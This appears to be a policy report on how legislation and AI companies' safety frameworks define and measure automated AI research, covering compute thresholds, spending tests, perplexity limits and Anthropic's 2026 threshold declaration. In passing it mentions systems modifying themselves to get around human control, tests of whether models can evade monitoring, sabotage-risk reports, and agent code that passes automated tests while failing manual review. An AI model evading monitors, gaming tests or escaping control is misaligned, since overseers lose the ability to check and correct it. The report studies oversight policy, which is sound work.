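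The bill comes closest to describing automated research in its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which includes a system's ability to modify its own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with any of these characteristics, while Stan describes them as warning signs for the new department to watch for. The phrase could reasonably be broad if it only identifies a warning sign, but a ban could cover an agent that edits its own instructions or writes itself a small tool, which many coding agents already do.

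An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, used self-modification more narrowly. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a definition limited to systems that operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people across most domains and could potentially modify themselves to get around human control. An agent that wrote itself a harmless tool would not meet that definition. The bill would have used the definition to direct a government testing program, where a mistaken classification does much less harm than in a ban.

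Both bills focus on a system that changes itself, but AI companies mostly use their models to build other models. An agent could design a more capable successor, train it and hand over its work without changing its own functions.

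## Can training compute or another single number pick out the models that matter?

SB 53's duties for developers apply only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The FRONTIER Act has the same condition. When US officials first adopted that number, in October 2023, no public model was thought to have reached it. By late 2026, Anthropic was training some of the world's most capable models using fewer operations than that.

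### Why lawmakers counted operations

A company can calculate training compute before the model exists. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of text. The model uses two of them to make a prediction, and the training algorithm uses four to work out the correction. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text, the total is:

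6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

The developer chooses both figures when it plans the run, so it knows its legal position months before anyone can test the model.

A training run of that size is also hard to hide. At 40 percent of their full speed, 50,000 H100 chips take about two months to perform 10^26 operations. The chips alone cost more than a billion dollars, and suppliers and the power company keep records of what they sell to a data center that size.

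Compute also used to be a good guide to capability. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, by outside estimates, and was better at nearly everything. A threshold of 10^26 operations was therefore about five times the training compute of the best public model in 2023, so it would cover the next generation without burdening existing products.

| Text | Threshold (operations) | Consequence | Status |
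|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | Duties since August 2025 |
| US export rule on model weights, January 2025 | 10^26 | License to export the weights of closed models | Withdrawn May 2025 |
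| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Developer duties, most of which also require revenue over $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | 10^26 | Developer duties that rise with revenue and spending | Introduced July 2026 |

The export rule was the only one of these to control the model itself. It covered a model's weights, the parameter values that anyone can copy to have the model. The Commerce Department exempted weights that developers had published for anyone to download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, so the control would have loosened automatically as published models improved. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

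### Frontier models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released some of the company's internal training data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stated that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

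SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and the developer rewards good results. Including this stage does not bring these models back under the law. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) cited a clarification that Anthropic's figure already includes it, and quoted the company as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

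The word "most" allows exceptions, and another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, exceeding the threshold. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer in California. But SB 53 requires the company to assess the internal use of its *frontier models*, and a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not one. Anthropic could run thousands of research agents on that model without having to include them in the summaries it sends to the state.

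Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Outsiders can see that a company has a large cluster, but not how it divides the cluster's time between training a model, running experiments and serving customers. A regulator therefore needs the company's records to find out how much compute went into training a particular model.

Developers can train with less because their methods have improved. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so that a given level of performance takes a sixth as much compute as it did a year earlier. At that rate, what took 10^26 operations would take this many three years later:

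10^26 / 6^3 = 10^26 / 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23

Running at full theoretical speed, a cluster at the limit in the remote-access rule for chips could perform 4.6 × 10^23 operations in about a week, but would take more than four years to perform 10^26.

The calculation assumes that the sixfold rate holds for all three years, that equal benchmark scores mean equal danger, and that the developer knows the latest methods, which leading companies often keep secret. It also assumes that an improvement helps a small run as much as a large one, which is doubtful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. He supposes, using made-up numbers, that this design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times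 as efficient. A developer that tried to match an older frontier model with a small run would then miss much of the measured gain, and the estimate of 4.6 × 10^23 operations would be too low. But the conclusion would hold even if efficiency only tripled each year, because the figure after three years would be 3.7 × 10^24, still below every general threshold in the table.

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, warned of the opposite problem. More models could cross the threshold as computing advanced and investment grew, which would extend the law to more developers. Both problems can occur at once. A company with cheap chips might use 2 × 10^26 operations on an unremarkable model while a more skilled competitor uses 5 × 10^25 on a better one.

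A compute threshold is harder to update than MTOPS, which officials only ever had to raise. It may have to rise to exclude ordinary models and fall to keep covering dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the state's definition.

### What the count can miss

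A developer can also transfer capability from one model to another at low cost. In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces answers and a smaller "student" model learns to imitate them. Suppose the teacher uses a trillion parameters for each token and writes 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data, meaning training text produced by a model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 2 × 10^25 operations. A student with 50 billion parameters then trains on that text:

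6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24

Whether the student meets a legal threshold depends on what the law counts. A recital of the EU AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the total, which brings it to 2.3 × 10^25, above the European threshold of 10^25. Without the synthetic data, the student would be well below that threshold. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, but the student is under its 10^26 threshold either way.

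None of these totals includes the compute used to train the teacher, although the student's ability comes largely from that training. If the same company trained both, it may still be covered because of the teacher. But a company that distilled a competitor's model by buying answers over the internet may never have trained a frontier model. New York legislators tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

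A developer can also merge two models, for instance by averaging their weights, with almost no further computation. Suppose a company trains a base model with 5 × 10^25 operations, makes two specialized versions with another 10^25 operations each, and merges them. Adding the totals for both versions gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but that counts the base model's training twice. The company actually performed 7 × 10^25. SB 53 refers to changes made to "a preceding foundation model", in the singular, and has no rule for a model made from two.

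The laws also differ in how they treat later training by another company. In California, the total includes the original training run plus any fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a startup downloads a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and adds 10^25 of its own. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the startup has arguably become a frontier developer, although it did less than a tenth of the training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, which here would be about 3.2 × 10^25 operations.

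The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, mostly copies California's formula for counting training compute but replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification". Elsewhere the bill defines that term as a significant change in how a *frontier model* is deployed. Merging two smaller models is neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, and neither model is a frontier model yet, so the definition seems to leave the compute used for merging out of the count. The drafters probably did not intend this and could fix it by using a different term in one of the two places.

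Training compute's largest omission for automated research is the computing a company uses to run its models. If a company ran 100,000 copies of a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and each copy produced 100 tokens a second all year, together they would perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, comparable to a frontier training run. The model's training compute would be the same if the company ran only one copy. It also stays the same when the company lets the model reason for longer, which can improve its results on hard problems.

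### Company size

Revenue and spending are facts about the company, so neither depends on how it built a particular model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee set the revenue test in California's SB 53 at $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Legislators later raised it to $500 million in response to opposition, according to the committee's September 2025 analysis. At the same time, they excluded all models below the compute threshold.

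Representative Obernolte's texts changed more. His June 2026 discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, used only revenue. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the next month, added spending on AI development and measured both over three years.

| Category | Revenue | AI development spending |
|---|---|---|
| June draft: frontier developer | Over $50 million in the previous year | No test |
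| June draft: large frontier developer | Over $500 million in the previous year | No test |
| July bill: frontier developer | No test | No test |
| July bill: large frontier developer | Over $50 million in three years | At least $1 billion in three years |
| July bill: very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in three years | At least $10 billion in three years |

The June draft would not have covered a startup that earns $30 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years, but the July bill classifies it as a large frontier developer. A software company that earns $600 million a year and spends $200 million a year on AI would be large under the June draft but not under the July bill. The July version is a better test of whether a company does serious research.

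Spending also includes much of what training compute leaves out. The bill counts money for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", which should cover failed experiments, synthetic data and the cost of running research agents. It counts amounts "paid or incurred" however the company books them, so a $1 billion purchase of research chips would count in full at once. If the company wrote off that cost over five years, its accounts would show only $600 million of expense after three years. Accountants would still have to decide how much of the purchase to include if the same chips also served customers.

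However, a company must meet both of the bill's financial tests to count as "very large". A company that had spent $30 billion on research but earned only $4 billion in three years would not qualify, so it would not need an independent assessor. The compute threshold also applies before either test. If all of the company's models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, it would not be a frontier developer, regardless of its spending.

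Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending thresholds instead of a compute threshold. It would cover anyone who had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Reason would prefer that every state follow common national or international definitions, because developers would otherwise face a different test in each state. That concern has grown since Illinois joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records.

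A spending test can identify companies with the resources to automate their research, whether or not they have done so. The test may also become less reliable as automation succeeds, because a company whose agents do the work of expensive researchers could make the same progress while spending less.

### How well a model predicts text

OpenAI has proposed measuring the model directly. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If the probability is always one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Researchers usually report the logarithm, called the loss. For a passage of *n* tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token:

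loss = −(sum of ln *p*) / *n*

A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a loss of about 0.69, and a perplexity of 10 to about 2.3. Lower numbers are better.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for using this measure in shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he reasoned that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and he expected new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He wanted developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a broader case for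 agreed limits eight days later.

Perplexity has two advantages over compute. It improves when methods improve, so a developer could not stay under the limit by becoming more efficient. It also does not depend on whether people or AI did the research, so a regulator would not have to decide whether an engineer who clicked "accept" had actually reviewed the AI's work. Pachocki described it as a benchmark that works "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process".

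OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The range that worried Pachocki is 0.02 wide. OpenAI's models would cross it in about eleven months at the old pace but in less than seven weeks at the new one, so a limit that seemed far off could be reached before a legislature had held a hearing.

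The measure's main weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed from the same data that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. During that time OpenAI's models learned to reason through long problems and to work as agents, almost entirely through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. A limit on perplexity would have missed the period in which AI became useful for research.

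Kaplan used Anthropic's data to make the same objection. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital cautions that the companies measured loss on different text and that the index scores came from different test setups. This weakens comparisons between companies, but the three Claude models all came from Anthropic.

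A limit could also change how companies train models. If they had to stop improving pretraining, they would probably do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned could bring its own alignment and safety risks. Nvidia responded similarly to the 2022 chip rule by cutting its chips' transfer rate and keeping their arithmetic speed.

Comparing companies' losses fairly would take some work, because loss is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91. If the first model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 130, their losses per token are 0.91 and 0.70. The second model then appears to have reached Pachocki's range, and the first appears far from it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses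 many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit.

Regulators could solve that problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which is the same for every model. They would still have to choose the text. OpenAI's own code is a natural test for OpenAI, but other developers can't use it. A shared public text would be easy to game, because a developer that wanted to stay on the permitted side could leave similar material out of its training data. The model would then predict that text worse but be just as capable at other work.

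Mowshowitz thinks the figures are still worth publishing, and that at first the trend within one company's models matters more than comparisons between companies. That seems right, because a sudden change in slope, like the one in early 2026, is a reason to ask a company what happened, even if nobody can agree what a loss of 0.69 means. Kaplan prefers to combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building the next system, with outside evaluators who have access inside the company.

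### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. Most supporters of compute thresholds do not claim that compute measures danger. It is still the best initial filter, because a university laboratory or a company that builds a chatbot for its customers can establish in a few minutes that it is nowhere near 10^26 operations and need not read the rest of the law.

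The EU AI Act comes closest to this design. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can present evidence that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its capabilities and number of users. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not provide a way to add models below their threshold, so a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations stays outside the definition until someone changes the threshold.

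Lawmakers should set a filter low and follow it with a more careful test. A developer whose harmless model is caught loses some time showing that it is harmless, but if the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody examines it. A threshold that immediately imposed expensive duties would have to be higher.

Even a low filter applies to each model separately. A company that trained 50 research models with 5 × 10^24 operations each would use 2.5 × 10^26 in total without any model reaching the European threshold. Kaplan has doubts about compute as a measure of a finished model, but he considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A filter based on all the compute a company devotes to research would therefore suit automated research better, but an inspector checking it would have to add up the research compute used on every machine the company owned or rented.

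## How have AI companies worded their own thresholds for automated research?

A compute filter only picks out models for closer examination, so a law also needs wording for that examination. AI companies have been drafting such wording since 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab) each publish a safety framework, a policy that matches dangerous capabilities with safeguards, and each framework includes thresholds for AI that does AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of its thresholds because of what it expected from future models.

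### Workers, assistants and speed

Some companies define a threshold by the kind of worker AI could replace. In 2025, Anthropic set one at the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work". This is easy to picture, but the job keeps changing. A junior researcher hired in 2024 spent much of the day writing code. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so a junior researcher hired in 2026 presumably spends more time on whatever Claude does badly. AI could therefore be able to do all of the 2024 job but not the 2026 one.

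Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, sets its threshold at AI that can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a similar level for a model that can do all the work of "any team" at Google focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. "Any" could mean at least one team or every team, which are very different achievements.

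To test a claim that AI agents can replace a research team, an outsider could give the agents the work that the team did last quarter and compare the results. But the outsider would need the team's code, computing budget and unpublished ideas, which only the company can supply.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer assigned to each of them as an assistant would, measured against how they worked in 2024. Specifying the year keeps the baseline from changing. However, OpenAI has never given every researcher such an assistant, so nobody knows how much difference one would make. An assistant might double the output of a researcher with a backlog of unwritten experiments but would do little for one who is waiting three days for a training run.

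Other thresholds measure speed. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace has to last several months. OpenAI decides what counts as a generation. Outsiders can look up release dates, but the time limit depends on which dates they use. The o1 preview came out 14 weeks before OpenAI announced o3 and 31 weeks before it released o3. A fifth of that is about three weeks or about six, so producing a new generation every five weeks would meet the threshold only if the count ends at o3's release.

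Google DeepMind's speed threshold requires that AI has already been used to accelerate development and that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It doesn't specify how much faster progress must be or which years set the historical rate. The first version, in May 2024, gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example, which Google DeepMind later dropped. OpenAI also dropped a concrete example. Its December 2023 draft gave, as an example of fully autonomous research, a model that finds and validates a twofold gain in computing efficiency by itself. An inspector could have used the company's records to confirm whether a model had done this.

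| Framework | Threshold | Baseline | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replace all research scientists and engineers | Its own staff, no year given | A trial inside the company |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Double the rate of progress, observed or expected | The rate without significant help from AI | Internal test results and forecasts |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (High) | Equal to a mid-career engineer for every researcher | 2024 | An estimate of what such engineers would add |
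| OpenAI, April 2025 (Critical) | A superhuman research scientist, or a model generation in a fifth of the time | 2024 for the speed test | Release dates and an agreed meaning of "generation" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Replace "any team" that improves AI | None | A trial inside the company |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress substantially faster because of AI | "Historical rates" | Internal test results and an agreed meaning of "substantially" |

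### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic has revised its AI research thresholds more openly than most companies, and it publishes a history of the changes with its reasons. In March 2025 it separated two levels it had previously treated together, one for replacing an entry-level researcher and one for causing a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling. Effective scaling combines growth in training compute with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that effective scaling had grown about 35-fold a year from early 2018 to early 2024. The acceleration threshold would be met if Anthropic observed or projected two years of growth at that rate, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35), in one year.

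The entry-level threshold became hard to apply within a year. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than the company would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy. The thresholds in the current version refer to the entire research staff instead of an entry-level researcher.

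It looks as if Anthropic raised the threshold as its models approached it, though some evidence complicates that reading. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain the risk that its models might pursue harmful goals, and how it had reduced that risk. But it had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gave a different reason for the rewrite, that one company's precautions achieve little if its competitors take none. Still, a company under a legal duty should not be able to remove a threshold two weeks after finding it hard to rule out that its model had crossed it.

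Version 3.0 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that "progress" could mean the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, released 37 days later, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities.

The difference is large. In the current policy, Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute triples and algorithmic efficiency also triples, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two such years in one, or 9 × 9 = 81. Now suppose AI makes researchers so productive that algorithmic efficiency improves twice as fast, while compute grows as before. The combined gain is:

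3 × 3^2 = 27

That is only a year and a half of normal progress, because 9^1.5 = 27. Without extra compute, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve three times as fast, by a factor of 27, to reach 81.

By version 3.4 Anthropic had also replaced the fixed years. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the pace the company would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest pace it has observed without them over at least three model generations. It must also be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. These conditions prevent a false alarm when a company speeds up by buying more chips, but they also make the result depend on a judgment about the past that outsiders can't easily check.

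For example, suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on a capability index before 2025, 14 points in 2025 and 24 points in 2026. If AI contributed little to the 2025 gains, the baseline is 14, and progress in 2026 was 24 / 14 = 1.7 times as fast. If AI caused the 2025 speed-up, the baseline is 10, progress in 2026 was 24 / 10 = 2.4 times as fast, and the company may already have met the threshold. Anthropic faced this choice of baseline in its August 2026 risk report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up, although it thought AI was a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

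### The November 2026 declaration

Anthropic stated in the August report that AI had accelerated its progress by less than a factor of two, but it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. METR read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. According to Zinner, METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 put the model "well below" the company's human researchers and described its effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends.

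The position changed in a document written for investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a company to file a prospectus describing its risks. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph:

- **October 26:** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward.
- **November 2:** It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.
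- **November 10:** It had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The last version is in Anthropic's *S-1/A-2*, the second amendment to its S-1 filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which may be why the disclosure appeared in the filing first.

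A day before the declaration, Anthropic had released an assessment concluding, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that METR had just estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and described the company's risk decisions as "a function of vibes". Zinner thinks both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the declaration concerns the direction of the company's research. METR (2026) was also uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

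The two statements also reveal a mismatch in Anthropic's policy. Its speed test measures progress across models, so the company can meet the automated research threshold without any single model crossing it. But Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, one of the policy's firmest duties, only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses that threshold. After November 10, the company had met the threshold without identifying any model that crossed it. The review may happen anyway, because the policy separately lists outside review among Anthropic's plans for this stage. If a statute were worded this way, though, a company's lawyers could argue that the duty had never begun. Lawmakers who use the pace of progress to trigger a duty should attach it to the company rather than to a model.

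### What "observe or expect" does to a trigger

Anthropic would meet its speed threshold if it were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so the duty begins at whichever comes first. Tests of finished models show how fast research was going months earlier. If a company's pace of progress doubles in January and it needs six months of results to be sure, its models will have advanced by July as much as they would have in a year at the old pace. A trigger that requires observation therefore gives regulators the least time when progress is fastest.

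However, a forecast is much harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Zinner notes that the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included forecasts for future models. A reader can know that Anthropic expects to meet its threshold without being able to judge whether the expectation is reasonable.

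Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a model became six times larger in effective scale. In October 2024 the company reported that it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its techniques, and that in one area it had relied on observations and "rough predictions" instead.

"Expect" also has no date or probability. A company that thinks progress will double in 2035 expects a doubling, and arguably so does a company that sees a 51 percent chance of one next year. A legislature could specify a period and a likelihood, such as "more likely than not within 12 months". It would also need to decide whose expectation counts. If only the company's actual belief matters, a company could avoid the duty by not making forecasts. The usual legal solution is to ask what a reasonable developer with the same information would expect. Similarly,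 under US export regulations, an exporter's "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen.

Such a test would give inspectors evidence to examine, because companies forecast the performance of their next models when they decide how many chips to buy, and they describe their prospects to investors. A company that predicted rapid gains in a prospectus would find it awkward to tell a regulator that it didn't expect them.

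### The same evidence under other companies' wording

OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that GPT-5 had not reached its High level for self-improvement, after tests that included replicating research papers and reproducing code changes made by OpenAI staff. Google DeepMind concluded that November that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of the company's levels. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these decisions show how they applied their wording in 2025 and are not evidence about their research today. Both decisions relied heavily on pre-release model tests, whereas Anthropic's November declaration concerned the pace of its research as a whole.

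A laboratory whose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before because of AI, and which expects a factor of 2.5 within a year, would meet Anthropic's threshold, but only because forecasts count. It would miss the speed test in OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold speed-up. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the forecast is irrelevant, but the current 1.9-fold speed-up might already be "substantial". Google DeepMind has moved away from counting expected effects. Its 2024 threshold covered a model that "could" accelerate research, its February 2025 version covered one that "can or has been used" to do so, and its September 2025 version covered only one that has been used to do so.

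A member of Congress who asked all three companies whether they had met their thresholds would therefore learn little about which was furthest along, because the answers could differ even if the laboratories were identical.

### Company policy as a draft law

These frameworks leave interpretation to the companies that have to follow them. At Anthropic, a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". That officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting a trust that helps choose its directors. Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

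Anthropic used such discretion early on, when it replaced the placeholder tasks that its first policy specified for testing whether a model could act autonomously. The company thought the new tasks were better, but under one reading of the policy, it had to amend the text before making the change. It then disclosed the problem and rewrote the ambiguous passage. The new tasks may well have been better, but nobody outside the company had a say in whether the change was allowed.

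The argument for leaving thresholds to companies is that they hold the data and can act quickly. Anthropic fixed the confusion between progress and productivity in five weeks, while the Wassenaar members took four years to add exceptions for security researchers to their control on hacking tools. Anthropic also declared its threshold met in November, although it could have kept citing uncertainty about current models, which is evidence against the suspicion that a company will always interpret its own rules in its favor.

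However, the declaration placed fewer demands on Anthropic than a legal trigger might. At this threshold, the company plans ambitious security projects, closer testing of its models' behavior, and logs of all critical AI development, which other AI systems search for signs of trouble. These would take real work, but they do not require the company to stop or slow its research. The policy also recommends that every frontier developer at this stage be able to show, for example, that even hackers backed by a powerful government could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It keeps a separate framework for complying with laws such as California's SB 53. A company that faced fines or a halt to training would have a much stronger reason to conclude that 1.97 did not meet a threshold of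 two.

The companies' wording is more useful to lawmakers than the procedure around it. A law could adopt Anthropic's distinction between faster progress and more productive researchers, and OpenAI's use of a fixed baseline year. It could also adopt Anthropic's requirement that automation be a "plausible" cause, so that a regulator would not have to prove exactly how much AI sped up progress. Anthropic also suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties. The first such duty could be to show an outside evaluator the unredacted figures, since METR could calculate the factor of 1.97 only because Anthropic had agreed to share them.

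## What can be measured about AI research automation?

Company thresholds for automated research mix several quantities, such as a model's ability to replace a research team and a doubling in the pace of progress. A company could reach either of these whether or not its staff still understood the work. A law could require separate measurements of four things: capability (which research tasks a model can do), use (how much of a company's research AI does), speed (how much faster models improve because of that use) and oversight (how much of the work people still understand and check).

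These four measures can diverge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Yet METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

### What a model can do

Researchers test capability by giving a model research tasks and scoring the results. Early benchmarks used machine-learning competitions, published papers to reproduce and coding problems from public software projects. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that most of these tests cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue.

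METR's time horizon measures a model's software skill in human working time, a unit lawmakers can easily picture. It is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 35 months.

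Analysts disagree about how fast the time horizon is growing. IFP uses a doubling time of about seven months, while *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, gives about three and a half months for recent models. Over three years, those two rates produce horizons that differ 35-fold. The horizon also depends on how reliable the model has to be. At a success rate of 80 percent, the best figure Chan and colleagues cited in March 2026 was 1 hour and 10 minutes, about a tenth of the headline number for Opus 4.6. A statute that set a limit of "eight hours" without a success rate would leave its main term undefined.

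Tests also saturate: models get nearly everything right, and scores no longer distinguish between them. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests by early 2026. To measure a model that can do work that takes experts two days, an evaluator needs tasks that take experts longer than that, and has to pay experts to do them. A legal trigger that named a particular benchmark would probably need a new benchmark within a year or two.

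AI systems that score well on benchmarks don't always do as well on real work. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR found that code written by AI agents often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. Models have improved a great deal since then, but benchmarks still favor problems with a clear goal and automatic scoring. Chan and colleagues note that real research has ambiguous objectives, slower feedback and many people to coordinate.

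The best current test of research judgment is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results for a given problem. The model describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes all the code, runs the experiment on a single H100 chip, and reports the results. The model then designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

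Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks, including selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. They recruited 24 experts, many of them recently at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had at least two attempt each task with the same coding agent and the same budgets. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. They then compared how much chip time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

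efficiency = expert's chip time / model's chip time

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's efficiency is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

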